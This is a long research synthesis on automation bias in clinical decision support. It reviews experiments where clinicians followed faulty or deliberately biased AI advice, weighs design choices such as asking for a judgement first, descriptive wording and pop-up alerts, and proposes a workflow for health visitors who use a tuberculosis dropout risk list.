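Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments that compared people who saw faulty computer output with people who worked without it. Those who saw it made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who did not. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 11% to 44%. People made many of the same errors without the computer, so the faulty output did not cause most of the errors among those who saw it.

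We can learn little about modern risk scores from these experiments. Three tested software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. In one, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw the ECG alone. The fourth study compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones, so it did not really test advice. Goddard also notes that very few of the healthcare studies stated how often the system was right.

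A more direct measure of automation bias is how often people abandon a right answer for a wrong one. This happened in 6–11% of cases in four other studies, none of which had a control group. In one of them, clinicians went from right to wrong in 6% of cases and from wrong to right in 12%, so the system helped them on balance.

Wrong computer readings have also affected real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

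The most dramatic figures come from an experiment, also reviewed by Sánchez, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even experts are susceptible, but the size of the effect may differ in a clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in real use and no patient's health depended on the answers.

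### A test with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

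Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the team used a model that it had deliberately biased. It also drew lots to decide which clinicians would see explanations, in the form of images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The clinicians' accuracy was as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
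| No AI | 73.0% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), while the standard model raised it by 2.9 (0.5 to 5.2). If both effects held in practice, a tool without explanations would lower accuracy overall once its predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five.

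The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that showed a biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations should have exposed the bias, but clinicians who saw them did only about two points better with the biased model than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

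Perhaps many of them did not know what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants in the same study (it gives the total as 572) were unaware that AI could be systematically biased. Explanations can also be persuasive in themselves. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that users thought for longer when they disagreed with a model that gave explanations, but also cites evidence that explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make people less vigilant.

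### Trained physicians and changed minds

Training should help if clinicians follow wrong scores mainly because they don't know AI's faults. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

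NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Viewing the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group viewed them.

As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group that worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, and the harm alone may be smaller. But half of the treatment group's suggestions were sound, so the gap on the three faulty cases was probably wider than the 14-point average. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using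 Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.

Readiness to follow advice is good when the advice is right. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Before receiving the advice, only 12% chose the right immediate step, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 26% would have sent the patient home on low-dose aspirin with an appointment in a week.

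After the advice, average scores across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The team randomised the patient's race and sex but gave every physician the advice, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second chance to think, with a researcher watching.

The physicians also benefited because the advice happened to be good at the time. When the team repeated the case with the versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, those versions sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A physician who had learned to trust the earlier version might well have followed the later advice and made the same mistake that 62% of participants had made before receiving any advice.

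Clinicians do not always follow a computer's advice, though. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases, against 74% for those without it. According to Sánchez, the model alone scored 92%. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described clinicians relying too much on AI or accepting its mistakes. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust in a tool after it made a few errors even though it was working as well as expected. Probably only some of these clinicians were right to reject the advice.

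### Overlooking patients who are not on the list

Most of these experiments tested what people do with wrong advice, but a treatment programme must also consider patients for whom the tool gives no warning. The most direct evidence comes from a small British study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that the readers typically found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI. The researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the effect in a screening clinic could be quite different.

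A tool can sometimes mislead clinicians and still be worth using. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening by two readers. Even if the AI caused readers to miss some cancers, they found more overall with its support.

Older studies differ on whether omission or commission errors are more common. Goddard cites an aviation study that found omission errors in 55% of cases and no commission errors, and two other studies in which commission errors were more frequent. Which error is more common probably depends on the task and on how the system presents its output.

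PATO's figures show how much omission could matter in tuberculosis care. Of the 28 patients in every 1,000 who will be lost to follow-up, the tool flags 17 or 18. Suppose a health visitor without the tool would notice half of the 28, and that she is equally good at spotting those whom the tool flags and those whom it does not. These are the patients about whom either she or the tool would raise the alarm:

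| How she works | Patients identified out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Without the tool | 14 |
| With the list, while still watching everyone else | about 23 |
| With the list only | 17 or 18 |

If a health visitor responded to every flag but stopped watching unflagged patients, more than half of the tool's benefit would disappear. If she could have noticed more than about 62% of the patients the tool is meant to find by herself, she would do worse relying on the list alone than with no tool.

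Her experience with the list may well encourage this. Only 10 or 11 of the 800 unflagged patients will be lost, so ignoring them will seem right almost 99% of the time, and people stop checking when a tool is that reliable. Most of the flagged patients will also stay in treatment, so she might come to see the flags as false alarms.

Tamil Nadu's display may be more likely than PATO's list to lead staff not to act when a patient needs care. PATO leaves a patient unflagged, whereas Tamil Nadu's application displayed a low probability of death for everyone who was not severely ill. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classes a case as normal. A nurse who has doubts about a patient may find it harder to act on them when the screen shows "2%" than when it shows no score.

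### Whether skills fade with long use

Staff who rely on a tool for years to spot problems might become worse at spotting them themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Sánchez describes in detail, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% of those from the three months after.

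A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study only compared two periods, and Sánchez lists other possible reasons for the fall, including a change in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and a decline already under way. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have been as able as before but less attentive when the software was off.

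A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the team took it away. They counted the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

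| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Their rate afterwards was higher than before they started, but the difference disappeared once the team accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. They apparently neither learned from the software nor lost skill because of it. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, so this result is not very precise.

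The experienced Norwegian doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before, while the Polish estimate for adenomas was 31% lower. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as Poland's, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The software also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while it was on, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

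Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens to staff who have always worked with a tool. A health visitor who joins a programme after it adopts a risk list may never learn to recognise the patients the list misses.

### From written cases to a list of patients

None of these experiments involved community health workers with lists of flagged patients. These workers' situation differs from that of the participants in ways that could make automation bias weaker or stronger.

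A vignette has a right answer that the clinician could have reached from the information on the page. PATO's flag gives a probability, so it isn't wrong just because the patient stays in treatment. Following a flag is also less risky than accepting a wrong diagnosis. A health visitor who phones a patient unnecessarily loses a few minutes, whereas a physician who accepts a false ECG reading may prescribe a harmful drug. The health visitor usually does more harm by overlooking someone, and researchers have studied that error least.

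A health visitor may know much more about her patients than a physician knows about the person in a vignette. She may have met the patient's family, and she can phone him to ask how he is getting on, whereas a physician who doubts ChatGPT's suggestion can only reread the same written case. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output, and may add little when checking takes much the same reasoning as solving the problem alone. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why radiologists benefit from a mark on an image that they can inspect, while physicians gain little from a written diagnosis. PATO's flag falls between these two cases, since the health visitor can check how the patient is doing now but not what he will do later.

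Language models such as ChatGPT also present their advice in fluent, confident prose, with reasons in which a physician can spot a false claim. A flag with no explanation is less persuasive, and health workers may find it easier to ignore, but they also have no reasoning to check. A health visitor who sees only the flag can't tell that a patient's score is high mainly because nobody has entered his bank details.

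Community health workers' working conditions probably make deference more likely. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, no other patients waiting and no supervisor checking whether they had followed the advice. An editorial on the respiratory-failure study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warned that time pressure in ordinary clinical work would probably compound such errors. Community health workers have less training and authority than most of the people in these experiments, and in the mammogram study the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead.

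The experiments are therefore good evidence that competent, well-trained people can follow wrong advice without realising it, but the size of the effect for community health workers is unknown. Researchers could begin to measure it cheaply with records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. They could show the records to two groups of health workers, with flags for one group and without flags for the other, and ask whom they would visit. If the group with flags chose fewer of the unflagged patients who later dropped out, the flags would be drawing attention away from people who needed it. Such a test would leave out whatever staff learn from meeting patients, so a programme would still need to repeat the test with current patients.

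## How can a score be presented so that staff still judge for themselves?

A programme can choose what staff see, when they see it and how easily they can disagree with the model, which will sometimes be wrong. Researchers have tested most of these choices, though often only once or twice.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI advice help or hinder clinicians. Only two factors had consistent effects. Clinicians who already distrusted AI were less likely to accept its advice, and clinicians did worse when the advice was wrong. Redesigning a screen cannot change either factor. The findings on clinical experience were mixed: nine studies found that experts and non-experts gained about equally from AI, six that non-experts gained more, and two that experts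 gained more. Explanations also had inconsistent effects. Only one study tested the order in which clinicians saw the advice, and two tested its wording. Three of the 45 studies included nurses, and two took place in real clinics.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the score

People who see a number before they have formed a view tend to adjust from that number instead of starting afresh. Psychologists call this anchoring. Staff who write down their own view before they see the score should be less prone to it.

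Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing an AI tool's estimates to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the estimates together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then saw the estimates and could change their answers. The software put a red triangle beside any finding that the tool rated at least 60% likely. Findings rated just above and just below 60% are about equally likely to be real, so comparing how radiologists judged them shows roughly how much the triangle itself affected their answers.

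| Tool's rating of a finding | Reported by radiologists who saw the tool first | Reported by radiologists who gave their own view first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The triangle was associated with an increase of 28 percentage points among radiologists who saw it from the start and 15 points among the others. The order mattered mainly for non-urgent findings and made almost no difference for critical ones, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully anyway. Staff probably see a patient who may stop treatment in three months as more like a non-urgent finding.

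Giving a view first took no more time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But once the radiologists had given a view, they changed only about 5% of the answers on which the tool disagreed with them, even though the tool was more accurate than they were. Overall accuracy was 90% for this group and 91% for the group that saw the tool first.

Other evidence favours showing the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answers to written cases. Average scores were 75% before any AI help, 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis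 and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Jackson and colleagues found only one study of order, which also favoured showing the advice first.

One reason for these results is that GPT-4 was better at the task than the physicians, scoring 87% on its own, so physicians who relied on it more would usually do better. When the physicians went first, the chatbot also received their answers, and its own answers became more like theirs. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, against 3% when it worked independently. A risk model that never receives a health visitor's opinion can't be influenced by it in this way.

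The physicians who answered first were also more willing than the radiologists to change their answers. After seeing the AI's response, they had to say whether they were keeping or changing their answers. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Working alone first added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or a minute and a half for physicians who followed the instructions fully.

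Asking staff to record their own view before they see the score is most useful when they have information the model lacks, as a health visitor who has met the patient's family often does. She can also help both the patients she named and those the tool flagged, whereas a physician choosing between two diagnoses has to pick one. If she has written down the names of her patients, she is less likely to forget them when she sees the flags.

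Having staff write down their own opinion only partly protects their judgement from the score's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates both alone and with AI advice. With the advice, their answers moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, whether the advice was better or worse than their own judgement. The advice had more influence when they were under time pressure, a condition most health visitors will recognise.

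### Describing a risk or giving an instruction

The same prediction can appear on a screen as "this patient may stop treatment" or as "visit this patient". Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared the two styles with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

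The team varied the men's race and religion at random. Some participants saw advice from a language model that the team had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or descriptive, which only flagged the call for risk of violence.

Participants who worked without AI showed no clear bias. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for Black men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When it only described the risk, neither difference was clear.

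The next table shows the factor by which a suggestion of violence or police help multiplied the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means the suggestion had no influence.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Description from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
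| Description from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Of the four figures for descriptions, only the clinicians' 1.57 is clearly different from 1. Descriptive wording protected people from bad advice partly by making all advice less influential, and the non-experts seem to have ignored the flags. Lay counsellors and peer educators know more about their patients than these participants knew about a caller, but a programme that gives them descriptive flags should still check that they respond to the flags.

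Advice that leaves staff more choice can also be worse. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, all of which five specialists had already rated. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and another saw one to three options to avoid.

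| What the physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| Options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

The model performed poorly on these cases, yet the physicians who saw its most directive advice did best. The difference from the "avoid" group was statistically clear, but the difference from physicians without AI was not. When the recommendation was bad, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and some wrote that disagreeing with the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Several physicians who saw options to consider found them confusing, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather see what to do. The single recommendation still misled some physicians. The share who chose exactly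 the treatment it named rose from 8% to 27%, and Sivaraman and colleagues found no sign that physicians were more selective when the recommendation was poor.

None of these three formats simply stated a risk, so the experiment doesn't contradict Adam and colleagues, but it does suggest that advice should be short. For PATO, one sentence would probably be enough, such as "about 9 in 100 patients with this flag stop treatment early, compared with 3 in 100 overall".

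Giving the risk in figures is better than using the words "high risk". According to the philosophical paper *Owning Decisions*, a system that only describes leaves people to decide what to do, but its information still reflects values. Someone who calls a 9% chance "high" has already judged which risks deserve a visit. A health visitor who sees the figures can make that judgement herself.

### Making people pause

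Asking for a decision before showing advice is a cognitive forcing function, a small obstacle that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Clinicians already use others, such as checklists and a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 members of the public.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI helped them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

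When the AI was wrong, people immediately shown its suggestion named the right ingredient in only 8% of their answers. This rose to 27% with one of the obstacles, but people with no AI managed 49%. The obstacles therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, and the team found no clear difference between the types of obstacle. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, people did about equally well with obstacles (57%) and without them (56%), so the obstacles presumably also led them to reject some good suggestions.

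People tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a programme that pilots one should measure what staff do as well as ask whether they like it. On the hardest measure, choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute when the AI was wrong, the designs clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Waiting 30 seconds before each of ten flags would take a health visitor only five minutes. But she would have little to think about while she waited, because PATO's flag, unlike a photograph of a meal, gives her no evidence to examine. A question such as "when did you last speak to him?" is probably a better use of the pause. She may be able to answer it from memory, and if she can't, she has a reason to phone.

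### Interrupting staff

A risk score cannot support staff judgement if staff do not notice it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared an alert that interrupted staff with one that did not, in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. As each patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, as it was at 596 of 7,732 visits, the system randomly chose between a pop-up window and a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score".

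| | Pop-up | Quiet notice |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The number of clinicians who chose to assess the patient exaggerates the pop-up's advantage, because they recorded this choice by clicking in the alert, and clinicians with the quiet notice first had to find and open it. Documented assessments are a fairer measure, and these were still about six times as common with the pop-up. But in nearly half of the pop-up visits where clinicians said they would assess the patient, they documented no assessment. They may have asked the questions without writing anything down, or clicked only to close the window.

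The pop-up left the decision to clinicians, who did not choose to assess the patient at 58% of these visits. It prompted them only to find out more, which fits better with staff discretion than a pop-up that gives them a conclusion.

Clinicians documented assessments less often with the quiet notice than with no alert. In the same clinics a year earlier, before any alerts, they had documented assessments at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The two periods may have differed in other ways, but perhaps clinicians who saw pop-ups for some patients took the absence of a pop-up as reassurance about the rest. A programme that uses both pop-ups and quiet notices should check whether this is happening.

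The main drawback of interrupting staff with alerts is alert fatigue, in which they see so many that they start to dismiss them without reading them. Vanderbilt's model flagged 8% of visits. PATO flags 20% of patients, so a pop-up every time a health visitor opened a flagged patient's file would soon become a nuisance.

The trial can't show whether the extra assessments helped anyone, because the team found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the following 30 days. The lack of recorded attempts also casts doubt on the scores, since the average predicted risk of a little over 3% implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts go unrecorded, but a gap this large suggests that the predictions were much too high. A programme should compare its predictions with what happened to its own patients before it shows staff a percentage.

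### Deciding which patients a person reviews

A tool can also save staff time by deciding the easy cases and leaving the rest to people. Massachusetts General Hospital has built one called TBorNotTB. The hospital isolates patients who might have infectious tuberculosis, and sputum tests sometimes miss the disease, so infection-control specialists had to spend an estimated half an hour reviewing each patient's records before isolation could end.

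With TBorNotTB, the treating clinician fills in a form about the patient's chest scans, symptoms, past tests and previous countries of residence, and the software turns the answers into a score. If the score is below a threshold, the clinician can end isolation without a review. If it is above the threshold, an infection-control specialist examines the case and decides.

The hospital's team tested the tool on the records of 104 patients who had tuberculosis and 104 who did not. It sent all 104 patients with tuberculosis to a specialist, a sensitivity (or recall) of 100%. It also sent about 76 of the patients without the disease and cleared the other 28 or so, a specificity of 27%. The team expects the tool to save more than 80 reviews a year, or about 40 hours of work.

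The tool wrongly flags nearly three-quarters of healthy patients, but it is still useful because a specialist corrects all of these mistakes, taking half an hour for each. Nobody is due to recheck a patient whom the tool has cleared, so a mistake there could put someone with infectious tuberculosis among other patients. The team therefore designed the tool to miss no one and accepted the low specificity.

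The tool caught all 104 cases (100%), but a tool that would miss 3% of cases in the long run could, with some luck, do the same. The team also adjusted the scoring on the same patients it used to measure performance, which tends to make a tool look more accurate than it is.

PATO falls far short of this standard, since it misses 38% of the patients who will be lost to follow-up. With a threshold low enough to miss almost nobody, it would probably flag most patients and so save little work. Staff can use PATO to help decide whom to look at first, but a low score isn't safe grounds for closing a case.

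### Making it easy to disagree

Staff should be able to override the tool in a few seconds. They need to be able to dismiss a flag, give a reason, and add a patient the tool did not flag.

The Vanderbilt trial suggests that few clinicians will give their reasons in an optional comment box. Clinicians left comments at only 40 of the 596 visits, and 32 of these comments recorded whether they had screened the patient or what they had found. In four others, clinicians wrote that the alert was inappropriate for the patient. Clinicians did not choose to assess the patient at 168 of the pop-up visits, and Walsh and colleagues therefore can't tell why in most cases.

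A short list of reasons would work better on a phone. It might include "spoke to the patient this week", "in hospital", "moved to another clinic" and "no time". The "no time" option is especially useful because it separates a shortage of staff from a judgement about the patient, and PATO's published totals don't separate the two. Health workers will choose it only if their supervisors don't punish them for doing so.

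Letting a health visitor add patients matters at least as much, because she can't correct the tool's omissions if she only responds to flags. Staff in Karur already did something like this when they admitted frail patients whom the triage had cleared. She has little reason to add patients if they can't receive the same calls, visits and food as those the tool flags.

### A workflow for a district clinic

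Suppose a health visitor has 50 patients who recently started tuberculosis treatment and has time to give ten of them extra attention. The programme sets the threshold so that the tool flags eight, which leaves two places for patients she chooses herself. Nobody has tested this exact combination, but each step uses the best-supported option.

On Monday she opens the list of 50 names with the tool's flags hidden and marks the six patients who worry her. At 20 seconds a name, this takes about 17 minutes. The app then shows the tool's eight flags, four of which are for patients she also marked.

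| Who chose the patient | Patients | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Both she and the tool | 4 | Gives extra care, and decides whether to phone or visit |
| Only the tool | 4 | Phones within a week, or selects a reason not to |
| Only she | 2 | Gives the same extra care as for flagged patients |
| Neither | 40 | Continues all the usual calls, visits and dose checks |

The app shows one sentence beside each flag, based on the programme's own records, about how many patients with that flag stop treatment early. It also shows the question "When did you last speak to this patient?" The 40 patients nobody chose have no score or "low risk" label beside their names. The app doesn't interrupt the staff member until Friday, when a single pop-up lists any flagged patients for whom she has recorded neither a contact nor a reason.

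Reserving two of the ten places for the health visitor's choices means the tool flags two fewer patients. This is worthwhile if the patients she adds are at least as likely to drop out as the two the tool ranked ninth and tenth. She can't judge this from her own list, because only one or two of her 50 patients will drop out. But if every health visitor in the district records her choices before seeing the flags, the programme can pool the records after a few months and compare the two groups. It could then tell staff how their choices turned out, which none of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had tried.

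## When staff overrule a score, are they usually right?

Making a score easy to override helps patients only if staff override it in the right cases. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas for more than 70 years, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. That record is the most serious objection to leaving decisions to staff, and programmes that do so need to answer it.

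### The case for following the formula

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a view. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the facts, using weights from earlier cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and he concluded that they strongly favoured the statistical method, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an article about his work.

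Later studies mostly had the same result. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of 136 comparisons from a wide range of fields. Experts predicted better than the formula in no more than 5% of them. Grove and colleagues published the meta-analysis in 2000.

A formula has the advantage of giving the same fact the same weight every time. A nurse may take a missed appointment seriously on Monday and overlook one on Friday, or worry too much about anyone who resembles a patient who died last month.

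A formula's advantage over staff lies in weighing facts, but people may still be better at noticing them. In one early study, a formula predicted which patients would improve after shock therapy better than psychiatric staff did, although some of the information it used came from impressions like those the staff formed. On this view, health workers should examine patients carefully, record their findings and use the formula to weigh them.

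Meehl also discussed the psychologist Gordon Allport's objection that group statistics don't apply to individuals. Allport argued that even if 80% of young offenders from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. But a probation officer who predicts that every such offender will reoffend will be wrong about only 20 in every 100. If she makes exceptions for some offenders, she will make fewer errors only if more than half of those she exempts do not reoffend.

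The evidence is less one-sided for diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic prediction rules were "rarely superior to clinical judgment". No rule in these comparisons both missed fewer cases and correctly ruled out the disease in more people than clinicians did. Clinicians making a diagnosis can examine the patient, as can the doctors who check Tamil Nadu's triage. Meehl's argument is therefore a bigger challenge to health visitors who disagree with PATO than to those doctors.

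These comparisons also set an expert against a formula, so they do not show what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and can override it.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts, with good reason, that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and we then hear that he has just broken his leg, we should drop the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that this one will probably keep him at home.

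Health visitors come across similar facts. If a patient with a low score mentions that her husband has thrown her out, the health visitor has a good reason to overrule the score.

Weak reasons for overruling a score can feel as convincing as strong ones. "He seems motivated" may be a real insight or only a pleasant impression, and a health visitor who overrules the score on every such impression will often be wrong. Staff need to know things the record omits and also recognise which of them matter.

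Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state this as an exact condition. Suppose the tool is more accurate than a staff member working alone, and she never rejects an answer on which they agree. The two together will then be more accurate than the tool alone only if more than half of her overrides are right, because each right override adds one correct decision to the tool's total and each wrong one takes one away.

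### A thousand decisions

Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is right 900 times. Staff see every answer and can override it. They correct 20 of the tool's 100 errors but also override 30 of its 900 correct answers.

| | Staff follow the tool | Staff override it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Tool is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

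Staff agree with the tool 95% of the time. Their final decisions are right in 890 cases, 870 where they agreed with the tool and 20 where they overruled it. That is ten fewer than if they had always followed the tool.

These staff override 20% of the tool's errors and 3.3% of its correct answers, so they are six times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. Their overrides still introduce more errors than they correct, because the tool gives nine correct answers for every error. To break even, staff would have to be nine times as likely to override an error. The required ratio rises with the tool's accuracy, and for a tool that is right 70% of the time it would be a little over two.

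The agreement rate can't show any of this. Here are four clinics that use the same tool and override it equally often:

| Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Agreement with the tool | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 95% | 950 |
| 40 | 10 | 95% | 930 |
| 20 | 30 | 95% | 890 |
| 0 | 50 | 95% | 850 |

A manager who tracked only how often staff agreed with the tool would see no difference between the best clinic and the worst. Setting a target for agreement would not help either, because staff could reach 100% by approving every score without reading it. A fall from 95% to 90% might mean that staff had started catching the tool's errors or that they had stopped trusting it.

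Counting right and wrong decisions is better, but it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 20 corrected errors would have left patients without help, and the 30 wrong overrides led only to unnecessary phone calls, these staff did far more good than harm. A programme should therefore keep separate counts of the flags staff dismiss and the patients they add.

### Who is better alone

Campagner and colleagues counted overrides in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. An override here means that a clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their own first answer. Most of the AI systems were simulated.

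| What clinicians assessed | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 202 | 238 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| ECGs | 71 | 102 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy videos | 410 | 649 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 336 | 350 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 | 9 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 494 | 345 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
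| Colorectal lesions | 954 | 251 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

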